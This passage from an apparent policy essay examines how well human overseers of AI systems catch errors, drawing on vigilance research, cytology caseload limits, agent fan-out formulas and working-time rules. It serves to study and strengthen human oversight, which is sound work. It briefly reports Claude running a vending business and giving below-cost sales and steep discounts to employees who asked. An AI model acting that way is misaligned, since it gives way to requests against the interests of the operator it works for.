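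This evidence favours different rules for different jobs. Someone who watches a live process alone needs relief within an hour. For someone who reviews cases, a right to pause is easier to defend than a compulsory break timetable. There is little evidence on rotation between two oversight tasks. Mackworth's observers recovered by resting, so switching to another quiet screen may not have the same effect.

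### Keeping the overseer active

If boredom is part of the problem, a deployer could give overseers more to do. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports mixed results. When people watched three displays at once, their detection began to fall from the first signal. In other experiments, people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for hours with little or no decline, but they missed many signals throughout. Slightly increasing mental demand seems to help, but increasing it further does harm. Added activity can also draw attention away from what the person should be watching, as Uber's tablet illustrates.

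Recording a judgment before the system's output appears gives the reviewer a task that is part of the job. A recruiter would have to open each application and commit to a view, so a skipped application would show in the record. The vigilance experiments do not test this practice, and there is no figure for how many more errors it would catch. It also has no obvious equivalent for someone who watches a continuous process, although a safety driver could perhaps call out hazards to a colleague.

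In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave 12 people with experience of marking student work 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most began by grading each answer themselves and comparing the results, but soon found this unachievable. One pointed out that they still had to read and assess everything, then compare it with the AI's grade. This gives some support for asking overseers to make their own judgment first in only a random sample of cases.

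Instead of relying on continuous watching, overseers can use software that Gaube and colleagues describe, which warns them when important measures leave a set range. These warnings suit failures that somebody has anticipated, but for other failures they recreate the problem in Skitka's experiments, where students with a computer aid missed events that it did not announce.

### False threats in airport X-rays

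Real threats are rare in airport security, so software called *Threat Image Projection* adds fictional weapons to X-ray scans and afterwards notifies the screener that the threat was not real. Screeners see more targets and get feedback, and managers can measure a detection rate they otherwise could not.

In laboratory research, people detect more signals when signals are frequent, and Mackworth's observers did better with feedback. *Vigilance and Target Detection* also reports that people who trained with frequent signals did better in later tests, even when signals had become rare.

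The size of the benefit at work is much harder to estimate. The 22 baggage screeners all saw simulated threats, so their results cannot show how they would have done without them. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also mention an undercover test in which screeners missed over 70% of mock knives, guns and explosives. Projecting simulated threats evidently does not guarantee good detection, though the screeners might have missed even more without it.

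If a recruiter were checking 1,000 rankings and 10 were wrong, the employer would have to add 100 fictitious wrong ones to make errors look ten times as common (110 of 1,100). If misses fell from 30% to 16%, as they did in the baggage experiment, the recruiter would catch an average of 8.4 of the 10 real errors instead of 7. At two minutes per application, the employer would pay for more than three extra hours of work to catch an average of 1.4 more errors. The recruiter would probably also reverse more correct rankings, because people raise more false alarms when they expect more targets.

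In hiring, inserting fictitious cases with known errors may be worthwhile only for occasional measurement. The case for doing it is stronger if a missed error can kill someone or the fictitious cases take seconds to check. The inserted errors would have to resemble the system's real ones. Students whom Bahner and colleagues trained on missed alarms did not get better at spotting wrong diagnoses, and overseers who learn to recognise artificial mistakes may likewise catch only those. Inserted errors could also help to prove compliance, but an employer that wants a good score has a reason to make them easy to spot.

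### Designing the overseer's job

Faas and colleagues ask what would make monitoring worth doing well, whereas stints and inserted errors leave the job itself unchanged. They use SMART, a model from organisational psychology in which good work is stimulating, allows mastery, gives autonomy, connects people with others and makes tolerable demands.

The study's 12 participants, students and researchers in psychology and computer science, mostly disliked checking the AI's grades. Some felt useless, bored or tired, and several were unsure whether their job was to grade or to oversee. One participant looked for students whom the AI had wrongly failed, and had a better experience than the others because the task seemed to matter.

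In a second session, the participants sketched the software they would have liked. Their designs grouped borderline and unusual answers for closer attention and showed how certain the AI was. Some removed the button for accepting each grade because it tempted them to mark everything again. One group added a "Board of Shame" for sharing odd answers with colleagues. From these sketches and the SMART model, Faas and colleagues derived 12 points for designers to consider, including variety, feedback, choice of method, contact with peers and a clear separation between the AI's tasks and the overseer's.

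These ideas are plausible, and several agree with the vigilance research, in which feedback and variety also help. But the workshops did not measure how many errors anyone caught, so they don't show that a more enjoyable job is done more effectively. All four groups discussed the goal of working fast and having fun, and two considered concentrating on the answers that were easiest to check, which are not where serious errors are most likely. Removing the accept button also conflicts with guidance such as AESIA's, which usually calls for a person to validate each action in high-risk uses.

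A caseload limit does not address whether one person should oversee a system all day. Faas and colleagues suggest combining oversight with other tasks if it is too dull by itself. The logistics company could have recruiters spend the morning on rankings and the afternoon on interviews, where they would meet the people their decisions affect. A law could hardly prescribe that mixture, but it could require the deployer to consult overseers about how their work is organised.

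### What evidence would settle the question

Few experiments seem to have followed people who oversee current AI systems through a full working day. The task in Faas and colleagues' study lasted 20 minutes, and most vigilance research uses simple signals on a screen. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found only four earlier studies of how attention declines during real work, two in radar surveillance and one each in baggage security and breast screening.

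A convincing trial would randomly assign working overseers to different arrangements, such as stints of 20 or 60 minutes, compulsory or self-chosen breaks, and work with or without deliberately inserted errors. Researchers would record false alarms as well as hits, to distinguish reluctance to raise an alarm from a reduced ability to detect errors. They would also log whether overseers opened each case. Control rooms and case review would need separate trials.

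Such trials would have to be large. To detect a difference between catching 80% and 70% of errors by the usual statistical standards, researchers need about 300 errors in each group. If the system is wrong once in 100 cases, each group needs about 30,000 cases, and more if overseers differ greatly. No small deployer could do this alone, but a provider with many customers could pool its customers' logs, and a regulator could ask for the results.

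If detection in control rooms fell within an hour and relief restored it, lawmakers would have good grounds to limit the length of a stint there. If people reviewing cases stayed accurate for two hours, as the breast-screening experts did, a compulsory break every half-hour would be hard to justify as a way to catch errors. If reviewers were approving cases they had not opened, it would be more useful to require them to record a judgment first, at least in a random sample of cases.

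## How many cases or systems one person can oversee

Breaks and variety may keep an overseer alert, but they don't create time to check each case. A recruiter who has to clear 600 applications in a four-hour morning has 24 seconds for each, barely enough to open the CV. Regulators should find overload easier to regulate than wandering attention because anyone can count cases and hours, though choosing a limit is hard. The United States set one decades ago for the laboratory staff who screen cervical smears for cancer, many of whom now work with software that selects what they look at first.

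### What people skip when time runs short

*Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day Using the ThinPrep Imaging System* (Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2010) tested what happens when cytotechnologists screen slides faster. An imaging system picked out 22 areas of each slide for review. A screener who saw nothing wrong in those areas could report the slide as negative, and otherwise had to examine the whole slide. Three screeners worked at their usual pace for three weeks and then as fast as they felt was safe for another three. For the last two weeks, the researchers asked each screener for about 15% more slides.

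| | Usual pace | Last two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Slides per day | 87.8 | 118.5 |
| Minutes per slide | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Slides examined in full | 25.2% | 20.1% |
| Slides reported as abnormal | 10.4% | 8.3% |
| Abnormal slides missed | 3.8% | 7.0% |

In interviews afterwards, the screeners said they had saved time by no longer glancing just outside the selected areas, treating subtle changes as normal and no longer discussing difficult slides with colleagues. Two of them worked to a timer. Occasionally, screeners could not tell whether the yeast they remembered was on the current slide or on one they had seen two slides earlier. The researchers had stressed that the higher figure was not a quota, but the screeners treated it as one. Treating subtle changes as normal means being more reluctant to flag a slide, which would help explain why they reported fewer abnormal ones. The researchers attribute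 most of the extra speed to screeners spending less time on the selected areas and doing fewer full examinations.

The study is small, and its published counts are slightly inconsistent. The individual screeners' figures imply that they reported 8.6% of slides as abnormal in the last phase, but the combined total implies 9.7%, and a drop to 9.7% could be chance. The rise in missed slides is based on only 32 cases. The screeners also knew that colleagues would recheck every slide, which may have made them less careful. But any overseer could take the shortcuts described in the interviews, and the fall in full examinations is consistent with those accounts.

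A modest cut in the time allowed per case can greatly reduce the time for examining it, because some other tasks take as long as before. In *Time consumed by microscopic and nonmicroscopic tasks in image-assisted gynecologic screening* (2016), screeners took an average of 3 minutes over a slide when they looked only at the selected areas. They spent about 60% of that time on tasks away from the microscope, which left about 72 seconds for looking at cells. If a manager cut the total by a fifth, to 2.4 minutes, and the other tasks took as long as before, the time for looking would fall by half, to about 36 seconds. A recruiter who has to open files and record reasons would have the same problem.

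### Alerts that people dismiss by habit

Hospital software warns doctors when a prescription might harm a patient, for instance because two drugs interact. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006) reviewed earlier studies in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of such alerts. Many of those overrides were probably correct, since an alert may concern a risk that the doctor already knows about or that doesn't matter for the patient. But doctors who see many unimportant alerts may click past an important one just as quickly, a problem known as *alert fatigue*.

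The number of alerts people receive seems to affect how likely they are to accept each one. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (Ancker et al., 2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians. With each additional reminder during a patient's visit, the clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder. Patients who trigger many reminders may differ from other patients, so the number of reminders may not explain the whole effect.

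An overloaded person tends to choose whichever response takes the least work, which usually means dismissing an alert but accepting a recommendation such as a ranking. The same tired employee could therefore override nearly all of one system's outputs and almost none of another's, without assessing the outputs of either.

If most alerts are useless, the provider should remove those alerts rather than leave the deployer to hire more people to review them. Similarly, under the EDPS checklist, an organisation should not put a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm into use until it has fixed the system's design.

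### Fan-out and the 70% threshold

Some overseers supervise several systems at once, and engineers have a simple formula for how many. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure a robot's autonomy by its *neglect time*, the time it can work before it needs attention. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, a paper on drone operators, defines this more exactly as the time before performance drops below a set level. *Interaction time* is how long a person needs to bring the performance back up. The number of systems that one person can handle, called *fan-out*, is then:

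fan-out ≈ neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose a person supervises AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. Each agent works for 12 minutes and then asks for approval of its next step, which takes 3 minutes to check properly. The fan-out, or the number of agents one person can supervise, is 12 ÷ 3 + 1 = 5. While the person checks one agent's request, the other four can work.

But with five agents, that person is busy every minute of the day. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, Cummings and Guerlain (2007) had 42 US Navy personnel redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles. Performance fell significantly with 16, and the researchers proposed that people start to do markedly worse when they are busy more than about 70% of the time. Applying that threshold to the agents would reduce the limit from five to three, since 70%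 of five is 3.5.

The threshold is only a rule of thumb. It comes from military simulations in which operators could not put off dealing with a target, whereas a loan file can usually wait until the next day. It counts busy minutes without regard to how difficult the work is. An average of 70% over a shift can also hide an hour at 100%. Less work is not always better either, because people monitor badly when almost nothing happens.

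Fan-out estimates tend to be too high. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, argue that neglect time does not separate how long a robot can manage alone from how long its operator thinks it can. If an agent goes wrong after 5 minutes but its operator leaves it alone for 12, it stays in error for 7. An operator who checks every 5 minutes when every 12 would be enough has less time for the other agents. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025), a dissertation, also attributes older models' overestimates to this confusion. The fan-out formula also leaves out the time a person needs to recall what each agent was doing.

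### Supervising agents and driverless cars

AI agents keep getting faster, and the formula implies that one person can oversee fewer of them as they do, unless checking speeds up too. If the agents in the example finish their 12 minutes of work in 4, while checking still takes 3 minutes, fan-out falls from 5 to 2.3. If a company kept one person on five agents, requests would arrive three times as often and that person would have 1 minute for each approval, even though the requests would be no easier to judge.

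A supervisor who checks one request at a time may also miss a pattern across requests. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine for about a month. Claude repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and the business lost money. A supervisor who approved each sale separately could have found most of the discounts reasonable. Somebody would have needed time to review the whole month to see the pattern, and a limit on approvals per hour would not have provided that time.

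Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the AI Act's oversight provisions suit agents poorly because companies build agents to run largely without people. Many agents also fall outside the high-risk category, so their deployers would have no duty to assign an overseer. A deployer can't determine from either point how many agents one person can supervise. Experiments on robots and missiles are a weak substitute for measuring people who approve agents' purchases or software changes.

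Remote staff who help driverless cars face a similar problem with less time to respond. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo has deployed its cars in 15 US cities and that they keep running into situations they have no set response for. Suppose each car works for two hours and then needs 3 minutes of help. Fan-out is 41, and the 70% threshold would let one person oversee 28 cars. But calls overlap. If they arrive at random and vary in length, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of between four and five minutes, which is a long time for a car blocking a junction.

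Ten people sharing 280 cars would still have 28 cars each, but the average wait would be less than 15 seconds because somebody is nearly always free. A legal maximum number of cars per person would not account for this difference. It would also fail when calls have a common cause, such as a power cut that puts out a city's traffic lights. Hundreds of cars may then need help at once, and staffing for the average day will not be enough.

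### A staffing calculation

Staffing is easier to calculate for overseers who review cases. Suppose a bank's AI system flags 1,200 transactions a day and a careful check takes 4 minutes, which makes 80 hours of review a day. If each person has 6 hours per shift for this work and is busy for 70% of that time, they can do 4.2 hours of checking. The bank needs 80 ÷ 4.2 = 19.05 people on duty, so it has to schedule 20 and employ several more to cover holidays and illness.

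If the bank hires 5 people, they have 21 hours between them, or 63 seconds per transaction instead of 4 minutes. If they give up their slack and check for the full 6 hours each, they have 90 seconds. If they spend 4 minutes on each transaction, they finish 315 and leave 885 for the next day, when another 1,200 arrive. The bank's managers will notice a growing backlog at once, but they may never notice that people are approving transactions in a minute, because the queue is empty every evening.

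The answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Minutes per case | Share of time busy | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 70% | 20 |
| 4 | 85% | 16 |
| 3 | 70% | 15 |
| 6 | 70% | 29 |

Since flagged transactions can wait a little, the bank might be able to justify 85%. It would still need to leave time for difficult cases and for talking with colleagues, which the three screeners gave up when they sped up. The number of minutes matters more, because writing 3 instead of 4 saves the bank five salaries, and an outsider would find it hard to prove the figure wrong.

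### The American limit on cervical slides

Some US laboratories in the 1980s paid cytology screeners by the case or set quotas of more than 200 slides a day. Congress passed a law on laboratory standards in 1988. Paxton (2010), in *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, traces the reform to a 1987 newspaper article about "Pap mills" whose staff had an incentive to rush.

The resulting US federal regulation, 42 CFR 493.1274, prohibits anyone from examining more than 100 slides in 24 hours, or from examining 100 in less than an eight-hour workday. The limit applies to a person's total across all the laboratories where they work. Under the regulation, 100 is an absolute maximum and "must not be employed as an individual's performance target".

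Below that maximum, a supervisor must set a limit for each screener and reassess it at least every six months. The supervisor bases the limit on rechecking 10% of the cases the screener called negative and on how often the supervisor and screener agree about the abnormal ones. The laboratory must also record how many slides each person examined and the hours they spent on them.

People who examine slides for less than eight hours have a proportionate limit of hours × 100 ÷ 8, so someone who screens for four hours may read 50. This turns the daily cap into a minimum average of 4.8 minutes per slide and prevents an employer from assigning a full day's quota in an afternoon. An inspector quoted by Paxton points out that a laboratory with one slide a year could in theory break the limit by reading it in four minutes.

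In 2010 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) settled on a system of weights for counting slides screened with imaging systems. A slide counts as half if the screener looks only at the areas the machine selected, as one if the screener examines all of it by hand, and as one and a half if the screener does both. A day with 60 slides of the first kind, 35 of the second and 20 of the third counts as 95 slides. A screener who never needs to examine a whole slide may therefore read 200 a day, at an average of 2.4 minutes each.

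Hologic's *Genius Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius Cervical AI Algorithm* (2024), the instructions for a system that shows screeners a gallery of suspicious cells, now gives each AI-assisted review the same weight, half a slide. This in effect limits the caseload of people who check AI output, and US law requires laboratories to follow the manufacturer's instructions for such devices. Article 26(1) of the AI Act might permit a caseload limit set through instructions for use, but does not clearly make it binding.

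### Whether 100 is low enough

The figure has always had little scientific basis. Gutierrez (2016), in *Cytology Workload Issues*, a presentation for the FDA, attributes it to expert consensus. The higher limits for imaged slides came from manufacturers' trials, and Elsheikh (2015) objects that those trials scaled up hourly rates to a full day, although no screener had worked one. One trial reported a scaled-up figure of 230 slides for a screener who averaged four and a half hours a day.

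Elsheikh's three screeners provide a rough test of the legal limit. By the FDA's weights, their averages were equivalent to 66 slides a day at their usual pace and 83 in the last two weeks. In those two weeks they screened for 6.7 hours a day, for which the pro-rata limit is 84. They would have been just within the limit, but they said they could not keep up that pace, and it probably made them miss more.

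The American Society of Cytopathology has recommended that screeners in a laboratory average no more than 70 weighted slides a day and screen for no more than seven hours. It also recommends that they examine at least 15% of slides in full, because they skip full examination under pressure. The 2016 timing study also supports a lower limit. The FDA's weights allow 2.4 minutes for slides that took an average of 3 minutes in the first part of the study and about 4 minutes in the second.

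*Assessment of manual workload limits in gynecologic cytology* (2013) provides further support by comparing three large trials. When people screening by hand read no more than 50 slides a day and spent at least six minutes on each, machine-assisted screening was only 0.81 times as sensitive to abnormal cells as manual screening. The benefit of machine assistance seems to depend on how rushed manual screeners are, although the trials may have differed in other ways.

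Hologic, however, reports that review time explained almost none of the difference in how many abnormal slides its 12 screeners caught, although their median times ranged from 46 to 148 seconds. The fastest screener caught 92.3% of abnormal slides and correctly cleared 93.8% of normal ones, while the slowest caught 98% and cleared only 72.6%. But the study compared different people, and the quick readers may simply be good ones, so it cannot show what happens when a manager makes one person go faster. More than a third of the slides were abnormal, far more than in routine screening. The screeners also fitted the study around other work, so the study did not test a workload of 200 slides a day.

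Other countries are stricter. PathologyOutlines, a reference site for pathologists, lists daily limits of 80 slides in Canada, 70 in Australia, between 25 and 50 in Italy, and 32 in the United Kingdom. Britain's Institute of Biomedical Science (IBMS) describes a model in which reading and reporting a slide takes 12.9 minutes by hand and 4 minutes with Hologic's AI. Even the time with AI is well above the 2.4 minutes that the American rule allows.

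The evidence suggests that the American limit is too high for imaged slides as a daily pace. Much of this evidence comes from Elsheikh and a few colleagues, while the main evidence against this conclusion comes from the company that sells the machines. Regulators are not moving towards a lower limit. New York has a stricter cap of 80 cervical slides, which a laboratory director may raise to 96 for a screener with a record of accuracy. The New York State Department of Health's proposed revisions, *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026), would apparently raise the cap to 100 for everyone and remove the exception.

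A maximum also tends to become the norm. The inspector in Paxton's article estimated that laboratories set at least 95% of screeners' individual limits at the maximum of 100, which defeats the purpose of assessing each person. He had never seen a laboratory notice a breach of its own limits before he checked the figures. Even so, a pathologist Paxton interviewed thought the limits had done more for quality than the proficiency tests that screeners must pass. Nobody can isolate the effect of the limits, because the same reforms introduced rechecks and inspections.

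### A cap, a minimum time or a duty to calculate

A numerical cap works reasonably well for slides because they resemble one another and each takes only minutes. Some AI oversight, such as checking facial recognition matches, is similar. But loan files can take anywhere from three to twenty minutes each, so a single figure for all high-risk AI would be arbitrary. The rules around the American limit would transfer more easily than the number, especially the pro-rata formula, the count across employers and the individual limits based on rechecked work. Gill (2012), in *Automated Cytology Workload*, told federal advisers that almost any lower limit would be an improvement but that adjusting the numbers alone was not enough.

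Weights would be necessary too, and they can create bad incentives. A screener who examines a whole slide uses three times as much of the daily limit. That is fair because the work takes longer, but it gives a hurried laboratory another reason to discourage whole-slide examinations when a screener is near the limit. Gutierrez proposed that software calculate each screener's weights from their own recent speed, and suggested that the regulator might keep the weights within a fixed range. Without that range, people who rushed would be allowed to read more slides.

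A minimum time for every case would protect the individual applicant better than a cap on cases, which guarantees only an average time. The deployer's software could enforce a minimum by blocking the approval button for 60 seconds, but it cannot make anyone read during that time, and an overseer who recognises an obvious case in 20 seconds would waste the other 40. Very short review times are more useful as a warning sign, and somebody should investigate if the recruiter's logs show 300 decisions of under ten seconds each.

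The third option is to require the deployer to do the staffing calculation, keep it on file and hire accordingly. This suits both the bank and the car operator, although the car operator would have to plan for peaks and waiting times as well as totals. Its weakness is that the calculation depends on the minutes needed per case, which the deployer has an incentive to understate. The law could require the deployer to measure this figure by timing experienced staff on cases with known errors, and to measure it again when the system or the mix of cases changes.

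These options overlap, because a duty to calculate would give each workplace its own cap. In the bank's calculation, each person has 252 minutes per shift for checking, enough for 63 cases at 4 minutes each. An inspector could check the logs against that figure as easily as against a number in a statute. The regulator would only need to argue with the deployer about how it measured the time. For uniform tasks that many deployers share, the regulator could also set a maximum, to limit the harm from a dishonest calculation.

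### Finding where accuracy drops

To choose such figures well, researchers need to vary the caseload of the same people over several weeks, as Elsheikh and colleagues did, but with dozens of overseers and a realistic rate of system errors. They should assign caseloads in random order and count both the errors overseers miss and the correct outputs they overturn. For agents, they could plant harmful requests among those awaiting approval and vary how many agents each person supervises and how fast the agents work.

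Lawmakers could set a numerical limit for a task if accuracy held steady down to, say, three minutes per case and then fell sharply, at about the same point in different companies. If that point varied widely, it would make sense only to require each company to calculate its own limit. If accuracy instead declined gradually with every extra case, no experiment could identify the right caseload, and lawmakers would have to decide how many missed errors to accept in return for cheaper review.

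## Whether limits on hours and rest rules reduce errors

An overseer with plenty of time for each case can still miss errors at five in the morning or at the end of a long week. Governments limit the hours of pilots, lorry drivers and junior doctors partly for this reason, and EU labour law gives most employees a minimum amount of rest. Shorter shifts give people more sleep, but their effect on errors depends on how the work is reorganised. In one careful hospital trial, doctors made serious errors more often on the shorter shifts.

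### How fatigue builds up

The pressure to sleep rises with every hour awake, while the body clock makes people most alert in the evening and sleepiest at around six in the morning. Dijk's *Human data at odds and in confirmation of the two-process model* describes experiments that separate these influences by putting people on artificial days. In one experiment, people lived on "days" of nearly 43 hours and were awake for two-thirds of each, so they took a timed test of matching symbols to digits at many combinations of body-clock time and hours awake. At 10 p.m., even 25 hours awake had only a small effect. At 6 a.m., people who had been awake for 5 to 10 hours still did fairly well, but those awake for 20 to 25 hours did very badly.

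Being awake for a long time and working at night do more harm together than one would expect from each alone. Someone who gets up at 7 a.m. and starts an eight-hour shift at 11 p.m. without napping has been awake for 23 hours by 6 a.m., even though the shift is no longer than an ordinary office day. A nap before the shift helps, at least in simulated night work. Catching up afterwards is harder because sleep that begins in the early morning tends to break up after a few hours.

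The effects of short nights also add up. People who sleep six hours or less for many nights in a row can perform as badly as people who have gone one or two nights without sleep, and according to Dijk some abilities take several days to recover. Sleep loss affects simple attention more than complex tasks such as holding several items in memory. It may therefore impair someone watching a quiet screen more than someone working through a complicated loan file, though nobody seems to have compared the two.

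Time on task also makes people sleepier. In *The Effect of Partial Sleep Deprivation and Time-on-Task*, young drivers rated themselves much sleepier after 50 minutes in a simulator than before (4.02 against 2.44). They were also sleepier after a short night than after a full one, by about the same amount (3.98 against 2.52). Breaks can help with sleepiness from time on task, but only sleep helps after a short night.

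### Whether people notice that they are tired

A right to stop when tired works only if people notice that they are tired. After many short nights they often don't, because they feel used to the lack of sleep and stop rating themselves as sleepier, even though their performance continues to fall.

People seem to judge their own performance more accurately after a single night without sleep. In *The impact of sleep deprivation and alcohol on driving*, 30 people's ratings of how badly they drove when sleep-deprived matched their actual driving fairly well. In *The Effect of Sleep Loss on Retrospective Metacognitive Judgements*, Sundelin, Jemstedt and colleagues (2025) kept half of 182 volunteers awake overnight, then tested everyone's attention, memory and arithmetic. Participants rated their own performance, and the researchers checked whether people in the better half had rated themselves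 in the better half. The sleep-deprived volunteers were right 55% of the time and the rested ones 59%. Guessing would give about 50%, so both groups judged themselves poorly, and losing a night's sleep made their judgment only slightly worse.

Sundelin and colleagues suggest that people judge their performance partly by how much effort a task took, which may not match how well they did. They also describe an earlier experiment in which people noticed fewer of their own errors after three nights of restricted sleep, but not after one night without sleep. Several nights of restricted sleep are probably more relevant to overseers on a regular roster. Overseers also rarely learn which errors they missed, so they have little evidence to correct a mistaken belief that they are performing well.

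### Fixed limits for pilots

The UK CAA's *ORO.FTL.210 Flight times and duty periods*, Britain's copy of the EU rule, limits airline crews to 60 hours of duty in any 7 days, 110 in any 14 and 190 in any 28. The limits for longer periods stop airlines from scheduling 60 hours every week, which would total 240 hours in 28 days. Crew members may also fly no more than 100 hours in 28 days and 900 in a calendar year.

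The daily limit takes account of the body clock. For a crew adapted to local time and flying one or two legs, the basic maximum is 13 hours if duty starts in the morning and 11 if it starts in the evening or at night. Under the UK CAA's *ORO.FTL.205 Flight duty period (FDP)*, however, the commander may extend a normal crew's day by up to two hours in unforeseen circumstances. A similar exception for AI overseers would need careful wording, because a manager could describe almost any backlog as unforeseen.

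*Promoting Rest* (Werfelman, 2019) reports a European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) study which found that these limits alone were not enough to prevent high fatigue on night flights. EASA's *CS FTL.1.205 Flight duty period (FDP)* (2023) now limits crews on consecutive night duties to four flights per duty. It also requires the airline to manage fatigue actively, including by ranking types of night duty by how likely crews are to be very tired as they begin their descent.

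EASA still uses fixed limits. Its *Fatigue Risk Management* describes them as a baseline, and in February 2026 the agency proposed updated limits for air taxis, air ambulances and single-pilot commercial flights.

### Rosters for air traffic controllers

EU law takes a different approach to air traffic controllers, whose work is closer to monitoring an AI system. Regulation (EU) 2017/373 requires each service provider to specify eight elements of its rostering system but lets the provider choose the values. Lawmakers left out numbers because they could not agree on any, according to EASA's *Action Plan on ATCO Fatigue* (2024). *Fatigue Management and Roster Best Practices* (2023), a conference presentation, notes that providers must also consult controllers or their representatives when they draw up and apply the roster.

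The table gives the average limits that providers set in 2023 for six of the eight. The other two are the ratio of working time to breaks and the number of rest periods in a roster cycle.

| Limit in the roster | Area control centres | Airport towers |
|---|---|---|
| Most working days in a row | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| Longest duty | 9.2 hours | 10.5 hours |
| Longest time controlling traffic without a break | 90 minutes | 154 minutes |
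| Shortest rest between duties | 11.6 hours | 12.0 hours |
| Most night duties in a row | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Shortest rest after a night duty | 22.5 hours | 17.8 hours |

The EU's rules on air traffic controllers' rosters test in practice the idea that deployers should have to set their own limits, with mixed results. All 46 providers in the EU had complied by 2023, and controllers' conditions had improved slightly. Researchers found critical fatigue in 5.6% of the duties they analysed, compared with 10 to 15% in a similar study of pilots. But the limits providers set varied widely, local conditions did not justify all of the variation, and a few providers ran rosters extreme enough to cause critical fatigue. National authorities found the rules hard to supervise without reference values, and EASA planned to add some to its guidance by mid-2026.

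Unlike air traffic controllers, pilots cross time zones, so the comparison with pilots does not show that flexible rules work better than fixed ones. Nobody reported an accident or serious incident linked to controller fatigue between 2013 and July 2023, but EASA considers reporting too incomplete to confirm that the rules made flying safer.

The same research estimated that night duty raised the risk of critical fatigue by 253%, difficult weather by 192% and monotonous traffic by 120%. Each further hour without a break added 33%, and each further consecutive working day 27%. *Assessing Fatigue Risk and Mitigation Strategies for Air Traffic Controllers* (Vrancken, Cabon and colleagues, 2025) lists night shifts, weather, monotony, lost sleep and long stretches without breaks as the five main factors. Monotony is not among the eight items in the regulation, so a law that copied those items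 for people who monitor quiet AI systems would omit a factor that is probably more common in AI oversight than in air traffic control.

### Managing fatigue instead of counting hours

A *fatigue risk management system* is a programme in which an organisation measures fatigue and adjusts its rosters under a regulator's supervision. It can supplement fixed limits on hours or allow the organisation to exceed them if it takes extra precautions.

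A company whose staff monitor driverless cars around the clock, for example, would estimate how tired each shift is likely to make people before it publishes a roster, perhaps with software that models sleep and the body clock. While the roster was in use, it would collect sleep diaries and short reaction-time tests from volunteers. It would let staff report fatigue without penalty and check, after every incident, how long the staff member involved had been awake. If the third night in a row proved dangerous, the company would stop scheduling it or add a second person.

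In an example from EASA, 5.6% of air traffic controllers' duties involve critical fatigue under the average limit of about six consecutive working days. The figure rises to about 7% with a limit of seven days, 9% with eight and 15% with ten. A provider that wanted ten-day runs would have to show how it was managing nearly three times the usual risk of critical fatigue. The researchers could not say what level would be unsafe, so someone still has to decide what limit to set.

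The system depends on staff reporting fatigue honestly. EASA found that controllers' reporting was insufficient and that a non-punitive environment was hard to guarantee. A contractor who oversees AI on a monthly contract has even less reason to admit being tired. The approach also needs enough shifts to reveal a pattern and a regulator who can understand the data. A lender with three credit officers has too few shifts, and in most countries it has no such regulator.

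### What EU labour law already requires

Employers of overseers must already follow labour law, whatever happens to the AI Act. The 2003 Working Time Directive entitles workers to 11 consecutive hours of rest in every 24, a break when the working day exceeds six hours, and a weekly rest day. Working hours, including overtime, may not exceed an average of 48 a week, which member states can let employers calculate over four months. Some member states also let individual workers agree to work more.

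A bank could therefore schedule five twelve-hour days of checking loan recommendations in one week, if later weeks were shorter and national law did not forbid it. The directive does not limit how many recommendations staff check in those hours.

The directive sets stricter limits for night workers, who may average no more than eight hours in 24. Eight hours becomes an absolute maximum if the work involves special hazards or heavy physical or mental strain, as defined by national law or collective agreements. A member state could include overnight monitoring of high-risk AI in that definition, which would set a fixed limit for the most tiring form of oversight without amending the AI Act. The directive also requires employers who organise work in a set pattern to take account of the need to reduce monotonous work and work done at a predetermined pace. Much AI oversight fits that description,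 but the wording is too general for an inspector to enforce effectively.

The Display Screen Equipment Directive of 1990 requires employers to plan screen work so that breaks or changes of activity interrupt it periodically, but does not specify how often or for how long. The recruiter's employer could comply by mixing rankings with interviews, but hardly by assigning four unbroken hours of rankings. The directive's annex also prohibits software that checks the quantity or quality of people's work without their knowledge. An employer who inserts test errors should therefore tell staff about the practice, though presumably not which cases are false.

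Both directives aim to protect the worker's health, and the applicant benefits only indirectly. The EDPS checklist's rule on cool-down periods also aims to sustain the quality of decisions, but it is voluntary. The directives do not cover people who are genuinely self-employed, and a deployer can move its oversight to a contractor outside the EU.

### Trials of doctors' hours

The strongest tests of shorter hours come from American hospitals, where residents (junior doctors) have often worked shifts of 24 hours or more. In a trial at one hospital, published in 2004, residents made 36% more serious errors when their schedule included these shifts than when no shift exceeded 16 hours.

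Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues tried to repeat this in six children's intensive care units in the ROSTERS trial, reported in *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts* (2020). Each unit used both schedules in random order, with four months to settle into each one and then eight months of data collection. Observers followed the residents around the clock for 72,102 hours, and nurses searched patients' charts. Two doctors who did not know the hospital or the schedule then classified each suspected error.

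| | Shifts of 24 hours or more | Shifts of 16 hours or less |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked per week | 68.4 | 61.9 |
| Hours slept per week | 49.1 | 52.9 |
| Patients per resident | 6.7 | 8.8 |
| Residents' serious errors per 1,000 patient-days | 79.0 | 97.1 |

After statistical adjustment, residents' rate of serious errors was 53% higher on the shorter shifts. Fatigue is unlikely to explain this, because the residents slept more and did better on tests of alertness. But the number of patients per resident had risen by almost a third, from 6.7 to 8.8, which cut the time available for each patient from about nine minutes an hour to less than seven.

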